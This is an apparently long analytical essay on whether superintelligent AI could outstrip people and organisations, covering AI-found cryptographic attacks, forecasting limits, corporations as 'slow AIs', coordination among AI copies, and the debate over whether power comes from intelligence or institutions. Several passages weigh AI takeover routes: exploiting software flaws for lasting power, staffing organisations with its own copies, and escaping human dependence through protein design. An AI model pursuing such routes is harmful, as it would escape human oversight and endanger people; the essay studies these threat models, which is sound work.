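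HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one. Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One dismissed the crucial idea as unworkable, a second found a way to use it, and after exchanging messages they agreed that it worked. Their human supervisor was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on matters like keeping notes.

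For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the work of finding a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a reduction of about 67 million times. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and doubling the length of the keys would restore the intended security. But longer keys would remove most of the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), observes that the attack required no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Green did not consider this superintelligent, but he saw no sign of a limit either. People sometimes find such flaws too. SIKE, an earlier candidate in a related competition, turned out to be weak enough for a laptop to break in an hour.

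Green says so much remains undiscovered because too few people have ever worked on these problems, even the older ones. If so, a few thousand more human cryptographers might have found the attack on HAWK, and the model's advantage was supplying the missing hours of work cheaply. This supports the kind thesis, since extra hours of work are not a new way of thinking. It does not support Yarvin's argument, which depends on the patterns having run out.

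The same model's work on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, fits his view better. Experts have attacked AES for a quarter of a century. The model sped up the best known attack on a weakened version by a factor of 200 to 800, but the attack still needs far more computing than anyone could ever do, and it doesn't affect the full cipher. The gain was much larger on LEA, a less famous cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack on a version with 13 of its 24 rounds needed about 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. The model found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs on a desktop computer in under an hour. These results suggest that enough human effort does exhaust the patterns in a subject, but that only a few subjects have received that much.

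On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that both companies had found weaknesses in cryptography that currently protects the internet. Each found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies have not named the algorithms or explained their methods. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers are unaffected, but they are moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. They also say that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Any cryptographer could have published them first, so the comparison is with the whole research community and not just with individuals.

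### Predicting weather, lives and politics

Other fields have limits that intelligence cannot raise. Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Some of the limits they list are too remote to matter much in a comparison with people. Nothing travels faster than light, but signals in a computer network already travel more than a million times as fast as signals along a nerve. A lack of evidence is a much closer limit, because even a superintelligence cannot work out what its evidence does not contain.

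Weather is the standard example because it is chaotic, so tiny differences today grow into large ones later. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather ten times as precisely extends the useful forecast by less than a week, and measuring it a thousand times as precisely extends it by about twenty days. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the real gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as gusts of wind double much faster than errors in large ones. Many meteorologists put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks. The best forecasts are already useful for about ten days, so even a perfect forecaster would gain only a few more days.

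Human lives may be similarly hard to predict. Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested this in the Fragile Families Challenge, reported in 2020 in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*. They gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with thousands of facts about each child from birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes for each family when the child was 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best predictions scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

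The teams used the methods of 2017, and a better learner might have got more out of the same data. But a parent can lose a job because a factory closes, and even a better learner could not have predicted that from an earlier survey of the family.

For politics and world events, researchers compare AI with superforecasters, people who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with ForecastBench, which uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes add the most to a score. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute expected AI to match the superforecasters around the end of 2026 if the trend continued. GPT-4.5 came out in February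 2025, and newer models may be considerably better.

Even a tie with superforecasters would be little evidence of how good forecasting can get. If an event really has a 70% chance of happening, the best possible forecaster will say 70% and can expect a Brier score of 0.21 on that question, because the outcome still depends on chance. Nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' remaining error comes from chance. Political events also depend on people who change their plans when they learn what others expect, which makes the limit harder to find.

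An AI could be powerful even in a world that nobody could predict, if it noticed changes sooner than its rivals and adjusted faster. A driver cannot foresee the traffic a hundred miles ahead, but gets there by reacting to it. This works less well for an attempt to seize power, because one serious mistake may end the attempt. Poor foresight would therefore make a clever agent's position much more like that of an ordinary plotter.

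### Problems that are hard for every computer

Some problems have clear answers that no known method can find in a reasonable time. A van driver with 20 deliveries can make them in more than two quintillion different orders, and each extra stop multiplies that number. Clever methods avoid checking every order, but most computer scientists believe that for many such problems, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows explosively with the size of the problem, whatever the method.

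A route 1% longer than the shortest is good enough, however, and computers find such routes easily. Genewein and colleagues point out that many of these limits apply to the worst case, and that approximate answers often take much less computation. Most of the limits are also unproven. One example is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how quickly the work of solving a standard logic puzzle must grow as the puzzle gets larger. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have already produced candidate refutations of it.

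Hardness matters most where an approximate answer is worthless, as in guessing a secret key. Doubling the length of HAWK's keys would cancel the new attack, because the number of steps the attack needs still grows exponentially with key length. If the mathematics behind a cipher is sound, modest extra work by the defender can defeat an attacker of any intelligence. But it is difficult to know whether the mathematics is sound, and December's announcement gives some reason to doubt people's judgement on that.

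### Waiting for experiments

In engineering and biology, someone usually has to build the thing and see whether it works. In *Rethinking AI*, Sarah Constantin still holds that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it, though she has given up most of her other reasons for doubting AI. In 2023 she argued that the machine learning systems of the day lacked something essential to human intelligence, but she now expects the industry to eventually create minds as fully intelligent as ours. She still doubts that papers and manuals contain enough information for an AI to invent things that work the first time, and she is willing to bet that no drug will enter clinical trials without first being tested on cells or tissue in a laboratory.

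Tests that nobody can hurry limit how much a faster AI can speed up a project. Suppose a project takes ten years, and two of them go on such tests, like waiting to see whether a treated animal develops tumours. If an AI does the other eight years of work 50 times as fast, in about two months, the whole project takes a little under two years and two months, which is only about 4.6 times as fast. Even at unlimited speed, the two years of tests would remain, so the project could never run more than five times as fast.

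A cleverer researcher can also reduce the waiting by choosing better tests. If the AI needed half as many sequential tests, the project would take about fourteen months and run 8.6 times as fast. TasteVal measures how much experimenting a researcher needs to reach a result, but its experiments run on a computer chip and may be a poor guide to work with animals. A laboratory can also run many tests in parallel, but this saves less time when the result of one test determines the next test.

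Constantin admits that she underestimated how much investors would pay for AI-trained robots. Robots could run the tests without people, but tumours would grow no faster. Her argument therefore counts strongly against stories in which a machine designs a decisive new weapon in an afternoon. It is weaker against a machine that has a few years, since an organisation that finishes ten-year projects in two would soon be far ahead of its competitors. It does not apply to work that needs no physical test, such as mathematics or breaking into computers.

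### Skills for gaining power

The clearest evidence that a useful skill can go beyond human performance comes from breaking into computers. Yarvin conceded that some servers on the internet must have flaws that would let an attacker in, but thought that even an infinite intelligence would not be infinitely better at finding them. An AI does not have to be infinitely better to surpass people. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in almost every piece of software its researchers tried. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI project in which AI discovered nearly a thousand flaws that could give an ordinary user full control of a machine running Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Programmers have been reading Linux's public code for more than thirty years. The project also drafted repairs, so an AI would gain lasting power this way only if it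 stayed ahead of the people and machines fixing the flaws.

Research also has room for improvement beyond the best people, though testing slows research on weapons and machines. Long-range political forecasting probably has less room. The limit for persuasion is harder to estimate, because experiments mostly measure changes of opinion after a short conversation, while someone trying to gain power needs people to take risks and keep secrets for years.

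There are few measurements of the skills a would-be ruler might need most. Nobody has tested how far a mind could surpass the best politicians at judging whom to trust, holding a coalition together or choosing when to act. Testing this would be hard because results take years and people disagree about what counts as success. AI may also lose some of its advantage in such conditions. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of their problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could have been chance.

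## Are large organisations already superintelligent?

An AI that diagnoses better than one doctor may still be less capable than a good hospital, which can do many things that no doctor could do alone. Similarly, companies and states design airliners and run national pension systems, which nobody could do single-handed. Some writers conclude that superintelligences have existed for centuries. If they are right, a superintelligent machine would not be the first of its kind, and the record of companies and states would be a fair guide to what it could do.

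### Organisations that improve themselves

Sebastian Benthall argues that large organisations are already superintelligent in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, an essay for LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about AI. He counts an organisation's computers, as well as its people, as part of it. Economists already treat organisations as having preferences, and many organisations are far better than any individual at achieving their goals. They also try to become smarter by hiring analysts, buying software and paying for AI research. Such self-improvement is supposed to lead from a clever machine to an intelligence explosion.

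Luke Muehlhauser, who had argued that AI could be disastrous, told Benthall that organisations are not versatile enough to be superintelligent. An oil company, for example, drills better than any person but does not write the best novels. Its members' brains also have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse. Benthall replies that an oil company has no use for novels, so failing to write them should not count against it, and that many companies already have warehouses full of computers.

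The reply about novels implies that a chess program is broadly intelligent, because a chess program has no use for anything but chess. Bostrom wrote his definition to exclude such programs. The reply about warehouses is better, and it becomes stronger as companies buy more AI, although a growing share of the intelligence then belongs to the machines.

One reader of the essay said that organisations suffer from severe diminishing returns as they grow, and another answered that they rule the world anyway. *What is the relevance of profit per employee*, a reply in the same discussion, compares a corporate profit of $48 billion with a world economy of $70 trillion. The profit is less than a tenth of one percent of that economy. Profit is a poor measure of influence, and states are much bigger than companies, but the comparison illustrates that no single firm comes close to running the world.

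Benthall (2017) later gave a more technical reason for not worrying. *Don't Fear the Reaper* starts from Bostrom's formula dI/dt = O/R, in which the rate at which a system's intelligence (I) grows equals the effort that goes into improving it (O) divided by the difficulty of improving it (R). If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence while the difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially, for instance by doubling every year. If the difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out, and the system gains only about the same amount each year.

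Benthall thinks it is plausible that self-improvement gets harder as a system improves, because the system will make the easy improvements first. Better predictions also need more data and faster hardware, which a system cannot get just by rewriting its own code. He therefore expects many systems to compete for data and computing power, with none in overall control. His argument is about machines, but it would also explain why companies that have tried to improve themselves for generations have not had an intelligence explosion.

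Benthall says the argument is not decisive. The result depends on how quickly the difficulty rises. If it rises only with the square root of intelligence, intelligence grows with the square of time, which is slower than an explosion but still speeds up. Even steady growth would eventually make a machine more intelligent than any organisation that did not improve.

### Slow AIs

In December 2017 two science fiction writers compared companies with AI, and both were more interested in companies' goals than in their intelligence. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Ted Chiang (2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang says the AI behaves as every technology startup would like to, growing exponentially until it has destroyed its competitors. He finds it odd that a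 mind clever enough to do this would never ask whether it was a good idea. He calls the ability to ask that question insight, and says companies lack it because the market does not reward managers for using their own.

Charles Stross made a similar comparison in a talk in Leipzig, which he published as *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018). He calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and dates their invention to sometime between 1553 and 1844, in a passage quoted in Tim B.'s *Notes from Charles Stross, "Dude, you broke the future," talk*. Boing Boing (2017) summarises his point as a warning about machines that put one kind of growth ahead of every moral consideration.

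Both writers suspect that technology billionaires fear AI because it reminds them of their own companies. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to Chiang, identifies this as an argument from projection, the idea that people see their own traits in others. Projection might explain why a billionaire finds the strawberry story believable, but not whether the story is true. For example, a burglar may buy strong locks because he assumes that everyone steals, but his neighbours may in fact be burglars.

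Chiang's point about insight has a similar weakness. A machine could consider whether its plan was a good idea and conclude that it was, because it would judge the plan by its own goals, even if it fully understood that people hated the strawberry fields.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare large AI models to markets and bureaucracies, which few people would call minds, rather than comparing companies to artificial minds. The price of copper summarises what thousands of miners and manufacturers know, and a buyer can act on the price without knowing any of it. A language model similarly summarises a vast amount of human writing, so someone who asks it for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. On this view, asking when a language model will become superintelligent makes no more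 sense than asking when a library catalogue will.

AI can still do harm, because bad summaries can do enormous damage without anyone intending it. Farrell and colleagues blame the 2008 financial crisis partly on central banks that reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing.

But their description fits a chatbot better than it fits the AI systems of 2026. They allowed that artificial agents were possible in principle, but said such agents were still very far from human abilities. Genewein and colleagues now list projects such as moving Bun, a program of half a million lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That work takes a long series of steps towards a goal. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi restate the earlier view in *AI as Social Technology*, which calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in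 the making. They may be right about motives, but a system can still pursue a goal that somebody gave it, as an employee does.

### An argument that would condemn companies

Katja Grace tests the standard argument for AI catastrophe by replacing "AI system" with "corporation", and finds that nearly all of it still works. Companies pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give a company a goal that matches what people value. A goal like raising revenue can serve everyone for a while before it does harm. A company also has far more brainpower than one person, so by the same argument companies should gradually gain power until they control the future. The argument implies that companies will probably ruin the world, yet hardly anyone believes that. Companies cause real problems, but so far governments and other groups have been able to contain them.

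Companies may not have taken over because they consist of people, who can hold them back, or because they are not smart enough or single-minded enough. Grace accepts that any of these might be the reason. But then supporters of the argument about AI have to include that reason in the argument and show that a machine would be different in that respect.

This is a reasonable demand. An oil company is already smarter than us and has different goals, so those two properties cannot be enough to predict disaster from AI. This does not show that AI is safe, since a machine might well differ from an organisation in all these ways.

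### Tasks that a group cannot divide

Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply, *Corporations vs. superintelligences* on Arbital, sets out some of the differences. Companies are superhuman at work they can split up. Boeing can design a much better airliner than its best engineer could alone, because one team works on the wings while another works on the engines. Some tasks can't be divided this way, such as playing Go. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at Go in 2010, it could have picked the strongest player on its staff, but it would not have played much better than that person.

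AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* makes the same distinction using Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. Companies come closest to the collective form, but they lack superhuman speed, since no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. They also lack superhuman quality. Ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to discover general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. This example is limited because an institution does not have to rely on its average members, and physics as a whole did discover general relativity because Einstein was part of it. But that achievement only matched the ability of the field's best member, so it still supports the claim that institutions lack superhuman quality.

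A group can do a little better than that by collecting many ideas and using the best one. Suppose each person proposes a plan for winning an election, and the plans score 100 on average with a standard deviation of 20, so that about two thirds fall between 80 and 120. The best of ten plans will score about 131 on average, the best of a hundred about 150, and the best of a thousand about 165. Asking all eight billion people would raise the score only to about 228. Each tenfold increase in the size of the group adds fewer points than the one before, and the best plan is still one that a person could think of.

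Even these figures overstate what the group can do, because they hold only if people think independently and somebody can tell which plan is best. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move surprised the commentators so much that one took it for a mistake. The move helped it win the game. A committee of Go experts choosing AlphaGo's moves would probably have rejected that one if a junior member had suggested it.

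Groups are also slow to react. A company with a thousand lawyers can review a thousand contracts in the time one lawyer needs for one, but it cannot review a single contract a thousand times as fast, because the later clauses depend on the earlier ones. Adding people increases the amount of work done but does not shorten the time needed to answer a question, and meetings usually lengthen it.

### Kasparov versus the World

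The usual example of a group failing to beat an individual is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played White on the internet against anyone who wanted to take part. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries joined. They had a day to discuss each move before voting on it, and four strong young players advised them. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

The game disproves the idea that enough people thinking together will always beat the best individual, but it is weaker evidence about companies. The World was a crowd of volunteers in which a beginner's vote counted as much as a master's, and nobody had the authority to make the crowd follow a plan. A company would have put its best players in charge and ignored everyone else. The World also discussed its ideas on a public forum, where Kasparov could read them. And it was only one game, so a single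 bad vote could have decided it.

The game also shows that a group can play far better than its typical member. Most of the voters would have lost quickly to Kasparov on their own, but together they held him off for months, and he said afterwards that he had never put so much effort into a game. The group still fell short of the best player in the world, who was not one of its members.

### Members who want different things

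The members of a chess crowd all want to win, but a company's members have their own interests, and Yudkowsky thinks this makes companies much less single-minded than the comparison with AI suggests. An executive may turn down a profitable scheme because she could go to prison for it while the shareholders kept the money. Arbital grants that tobacco companies have behaved like psychopaths towards the outside world, but the people who run them would refuse a plan that killed them and their families, even if it greatly increased sales.

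Companies are also bad at pooling judgement about strategy. Forecasts can be pooled with a prediction market, in which people bet on what will happen and the odds combine what they know. Few companies run one for their staff, and Yudkowsky suspects this is because the results embarrass managers. No comparable method exists for choosing a strategy, and he thinks companies often act less cleverly than their chief executives would alone.

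This answers Grace's challenge for today's companies, which are not much smarter than their best members at strategy, react slowly, and depend on people who would refuse to destroy the world. It does not show that a machine would lack these limits. The differences Yudkowsky lists include an AI's ability to rewrite its own basic methods, run perfectly cooperative copies of itself, and get far ahead of every rival before they can respond. Benthall's paper disputes the self-rewriting and the decisive lead. Whether copies would cooperate is a separate question.

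The Go example became harder to interpret in 2016, when a company beat one of the best Go players in the world by building AlphaGo. If an organisation's computers are part of it, as Benthall says, the company had become superhuman at Go. Otherwise, the company was still at the human level and only owned a program that played better.

### Definitions that name an opponent

One way to avoid this confusion is to specify which people a system has to beat and how long they have. In the t-AGI framework, a one-hour AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have an hour for each task. A one-month AGI does the same when they have a month. The framework extends to groups by adding a number, n, of experts working together. One proposed standard for superintelligence is beating all eight billion people working together for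 a year.

Nobody could organise such a contest, and time alone is a rough measure of difficulty. An expert might spend a month summarising a very long book and another month learning how a strange new machine works. The summary can be done chapter by chapter, but understanding the machine means building up ideas that all depend on one another. A system could be good at summarising long books for years before it could work out how such a machine works.

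Google DeepMind's standard is easier to picture. It pits the system against tens of thousands of experts with ten years and the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues chose that many experts because it is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. The human side can use whatever works best, whether a team of the ideal size or its single strongest member, such as Kasparov in a chess match.

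Fixing the date of the comparison matters because every expert relies on other people's work. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that human intelligence comes mainly from learning from one another over generations. A physicist in 2010 has learned from centuries of other people's work, and one in 2026 can also ask an AI. A comparison with "a human" therefore means little unless we specify what that human has been able to learn and use.

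No existing organisation is superintelligent by DeepMind's standard, which requires a system to outperform large organisations at virtually everything. Good's older standard requires only that a machine outperform the cleverest individual at every kind of thinking. Companies still fall short of it, because on tasks that can't be divided among people, they can only match the best person they can hire. Companies do outperform any individual at many important tasks, and people who call them superintelligent usually have this weaker standard in mind.

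### The cost of coordination

DeepMind describes the experts as "well-coordinated", but coordinating them would be most of the difficulty. If 20,000 experts worked for ten years, they would put in 200,000 expert-years, which is more than most scientific problems have ever received. But they would also form about 200 million pairs (20,000 × 19,999 ÷ 2), and any pair might have something to tell each other. If every pair talked for one hour a year, each expert would spend 19,999 hours a year in conversation, and a year has only 8,760.

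Organisations deal with this by preventing most of the conversations. If every ten people report to one manager, and every ten managers to another, about 22,000 reporting lines replace the 200 million pairs. But two experts in different halves of the organisation can then reach each other only through nine managers, so a message is passed on ten times. If each exchange preserves 90% of what matters, only about a third of what matters arrives. Real organisations have shortcuts, such as conferences and lunch, but a chemist may still spend years on a problem that someone three floors up has already solved.

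A machine would therefore have to beat much less than 200,000 years of perfectly combined thought to outperform these experts. Nobody can say exactly how high that standard is, because it depends on how well such a group could work together. In mathematics, the closest thing to a test is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026, because mathematicians had failed to find one in more than 160 years. It is an imperfect test, since a person guided Claude and no group of 20,000 people had spent a decade on the problem.

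### Organisations made of copies

Copies of an AI could avoid some of these difficulties. A new employee needs months to learn how a company works, while a new copy starts with everything the original knew. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI chief executive could, fairly literally, talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of managers. If 20,000 copies each wrote a one-page report every day, they would produce about 65 books' worth of reading daily. No human executive could keep up, but current models can read several books in seconds.

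Copies would start out identical but learn different things as they worked, so they would have to keep telling each other what they had found. Communicating would be easy for them, but reading every report would still take computing power that could have gone into the work.

A film villain has to recruit scientists and keep them loyal, but a machine with enough computing power could staff a research department with copies of itself, at least for work that needs only a computer. It would then command an organisation without persuading or paying anyone to join. On the deflationary view, a machine would have to take command of institutions from people, but for this kind of work it might not have to.

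However, copies might not want the same thing. Two copies that both want to cure malaria can share the work, but two copies that each want the highest score for themselves are rivals, because each wants a different copy to win. Yudkowsky's copies would cooperate perfectly only if they had shared goals, like curing malaria.

The larger doubt is whether many copies of an AI can achieve more than one clever mind with a lot of time. According to Genewein and colleagues, human groups gain from working in parallel and from having members with different specialities. Copies clearly gain from parallel work, but the specialities in present AI teams are often superficial, because each copy is the same model with different instructions. It is an open question how much smarter such a team can become than its members.

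Shared errors limit how much a group gains from adding members. If a thousand people estimate a quantity and their mistakes are unrelated, averaging the estimates makes the typical error about 32 times smaller. If their mistakes instead have a correlation of, for illustration, 0.2, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, averaging makes the error only about 2.2 times smaller. Five people with unrelated mistakes would do as well, and a million estimates would hardly improve on it. If the mistakes are identical, averaging doesn't reduce the error at all. People's mistakes are related, since they read the same textbooks, but the correlation is probably higher among copies of an AI, which have the same training and the same blind spots.

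Copies of the same model don't always reason alike. In the attack on HAWK, one copy of Claude Mythos Preview dismissed the crucial idea and another found a way to use it. Different starting points and a little randomness can lead identical models to different approaches. An organisation could also mix models from several companies, though they would not understand each other as easily as copies do.

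A shared error does little harm where something outside the group can catch it. If a thousand copies of an AI all believe a faulty proof, the proof checker Lean will still reject it. Politics and business strategy have no such check, and an argument that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others it talks to. If everyone in a human cabinet agrees at once, they have reason to worry that they have missed something, and a cabinet of copies would have much more reason to worry.

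## Does power come from intelligence or from tools, allies and institutions?

According to the power thesis, what a superintelligence could achieve depends on what it commands, not on its intelligence. The thesis starts from the idea that even a cabinet of AI copies that never made a mistake would need somebody to carry out its decisions.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, made the best-known recent case for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity, which changed nearly everything over several decades while people stayed in charge of it.

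### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the word "intelligence" because they think it can't be measured across species on a single scale. They write about capability and power instead, and think power is what matters, because a very capable system that never gained power would be no threat.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people owe their power to technology, not biology. People can alter the planet's climate today but could not fifty thousand years ago. Human bodies and brains have hardly changed in that time, while knowledge and tools have changed enormously. In their view, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their distant ancestors.

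If AI is one more technology of this sort, it should add to the power of the people who use it. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with AI's help. They admit chess is an exception, because a player with a good chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. They attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. Where it does matter, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the part that needs speed, and people control the rest.

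People might lose control of AI if it becomes more capable, gains power through that capability, and then becomes too powerful to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely. They say that people who fear superintelligence expect a capable enough system to get power whatever anyone does, and so concentrate on giving it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from getting that power. For instance, a hospital could let an AI plan its staff rota without letting it read patients' records or spend money.

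The historical step is weaker than it looks. Human power grew while brains stayed the same, so the history shows how much technology can do for one kind of brain, but not what a better brain would do. Humans and chimpanzees do have different brains, and the difference in power between them is vast. Chimpanzees in a zoo live surrounded by human technology and get very little power from it.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), asks how people developed technology if not through intelligence. Tools and institutions are products of minds, and an AI can use tools, hire people and direct other AIs. oliviahelens also objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with "people acting with AI", because every improvement in the machine then counts as an improvement in the people. After Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted teams of one person and one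 computer, and argued for years that they beat computers playing alone. By about 2013 the person had nothing left to contribute, but under this comparison someone who only copied the program's moves would still count as being as good at chess as the program.

Machines sometimes win for reasons other than speed. oliviahelens gives the example of predicting a protein's shape, where accuracy had stalled at around 40% before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Faster reactions would not have closed that gap. The earlier results also came from computer methods, however, so the example compares AI with older tools, not with unaided people.

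Treating people and their AI as one unit makes sense in a conflict, since people resisting a dangerous AI would have AI of their own. Their AI helps only if it is about as good as the one they are resisting and is really on their side. If they check a machine's plan with a second copy of the same machine, that copy may not be on their side.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction is undecided. According to oliviahelens, the Forecasting Research Institute now expects AI to match superforecasters by mid-2027, somewhat later than it expected in 2025. On persuasion, oliviahelens cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters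 most of the time. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same complaint about an earlier test, in which the most anyone could lose was a £20 bonus, which went to charity.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor say now

In a September 2025 guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They applied this even to recursive self-improvement, which Good expected to produce an intelligence explosion. A better design does not by itself bring a system more customers, permits or factories.

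Narayanan qualified the framework in a July 2026 lecture to a machine learning conference, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said it holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. In September, commenting on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI now leads, he still thought the bottlenecks were external and offered software as evidence. At many companies AI now writes almost all the code, yet they still need engineers and release new versions only moderately faster. He expects people to keep the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify and therefore hard to hand over to AI. But he also said that human control can break at "full" self-improvement, when no people are left in the process, and he wants regulators to concentrate on it.

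A second qualification is that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). A hospital may need years to change its procedures around a new system, but a criminal can use the same system against the hospital's computers on the day it comes out. Slow institutions therefore delay AI's benefits more reliably than its misuse. In an interview with Yascha Mounk the same year, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan was as confident as ever that the wider changes would take decades.

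All of this is consistent with the power thesis. If a company removed every person from its research, an institution would have made that decision, and Narayanan could say that the AI had only the power people gave it. But the concession matters because, once people have left the process, their chance of regaining control depends on how well they can understand what the system is doing, and that depends partly on how intelligent the system is.

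### A brain in an octopus

François Chollet, a French AI researcher, made a more radical argument in 2017 in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He denied that a mind has any general intelligence apart from its body and surroundings. A human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days, because it is built for a body with hands that can grab and eyes on a moving head. Children who grow up in the wild without human company never properly learn to speak. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, by Crivello, reproduces a summary in which Chollet says that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation, not in the brain, and that our surroundings now hold us back more than our brains do.

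Chollet concluded that a better brain doesn't bring proportionally more power, because if it did, people with exceptionally high IQs would already run the world. He also concluded that no single AI will be able to build one better than itself, because it will have taken all of civilisation to build a superhuman AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answers Chollet's point about IQ in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He notes that people differ little from one another. Einstein's brain, for example, was not a hundred times the usual size and did not run ten thousand times faster. He argues that inferring the limits of intelligence from the cleverest humans is like inferring from the cleverest chimpanzees that no animal would ever walk on the moon.

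On the octopus, Yudkowsky agrees that every mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but says this leaves open how much. He illustrates this with a rule for predicting flips of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of heads next time at (M + 1) / (M + N + 2), which is one half before the first flip. Suppose the coin lands heads 73% of the time and an insider knows this. A newcomer who has seen 146 heads in 200 flips will estimate 147/202, or 72.8%, which is almost as accurate as the insider's figure. The newcomer can also use the rule to learn the bias of a different coin, which a person who can only ever answer "73%" cannot do.

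Chollet cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem is correct, but most of those problems have no pattern. The actual world is full of patterns, which is why people could still solve problems on the moon.

Yudkowsky's main evidence about the role of civilisation comes from Go. Human masters learn from teachers and centuries of recorded games, so most of their skill is stored outside any one brain, as Chollet says. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and surpassed all the human masters after three days of playing against itself. A learner can therefore sometimes do without the stored knowledge and work out something better by itself.

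The program could do this because the rules of Go determine exactly what follows from every move, so it could play millions of games inside the computer. The newcomer in the coin example can likewise watch 200 flips without losing anything. Nobody has rules that exact for running a port or a ministry, so a newcomer there has to learn from real attempts, which take time and annoy people when they fail.

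Another of Yudkowsky's examples supports Chollet as much as it supports him. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not have understood why it cools a room, because they did not know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. Yudkowsky takes this to show that a more advanced mind could have plans we would not recognise as plans. But people in 2017 did not have better brains than people in 1517. And an engineer who travelled back with the design would have needed a patron, very good metalworkers and many years to build one, because there were no compressors, refrigerants or power stations.

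Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could escape this dependence. If it learned to design proteins to order, it could build biological machinery, then machines that copy themselves, and after that it would hardly need the human economy. That would refute the power thesis. But nobody has shown that this is possible, and at the start the AI would need a laboratory and would have to wait for physical tests.

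Chollet's more recent remarks are about current AI. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Derek Thompson (2026) quotes him as saying that AI still "cannot operate without supervision" and that it has not taken over any job from 2022 end to end. This claim is better supported than the one about octopuses, but a new model could make it false.

### Starting with no friends

Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, makes a more practical version of the argument. In his replies to readers, he says much of the knowledge an AI would need to gain power is not on the internet. It is scattered in small pieces through companies and industries. A foreman may know that one supplier always delivers late in winter but never have written it down. Some of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning the people who have it could not put it into words.

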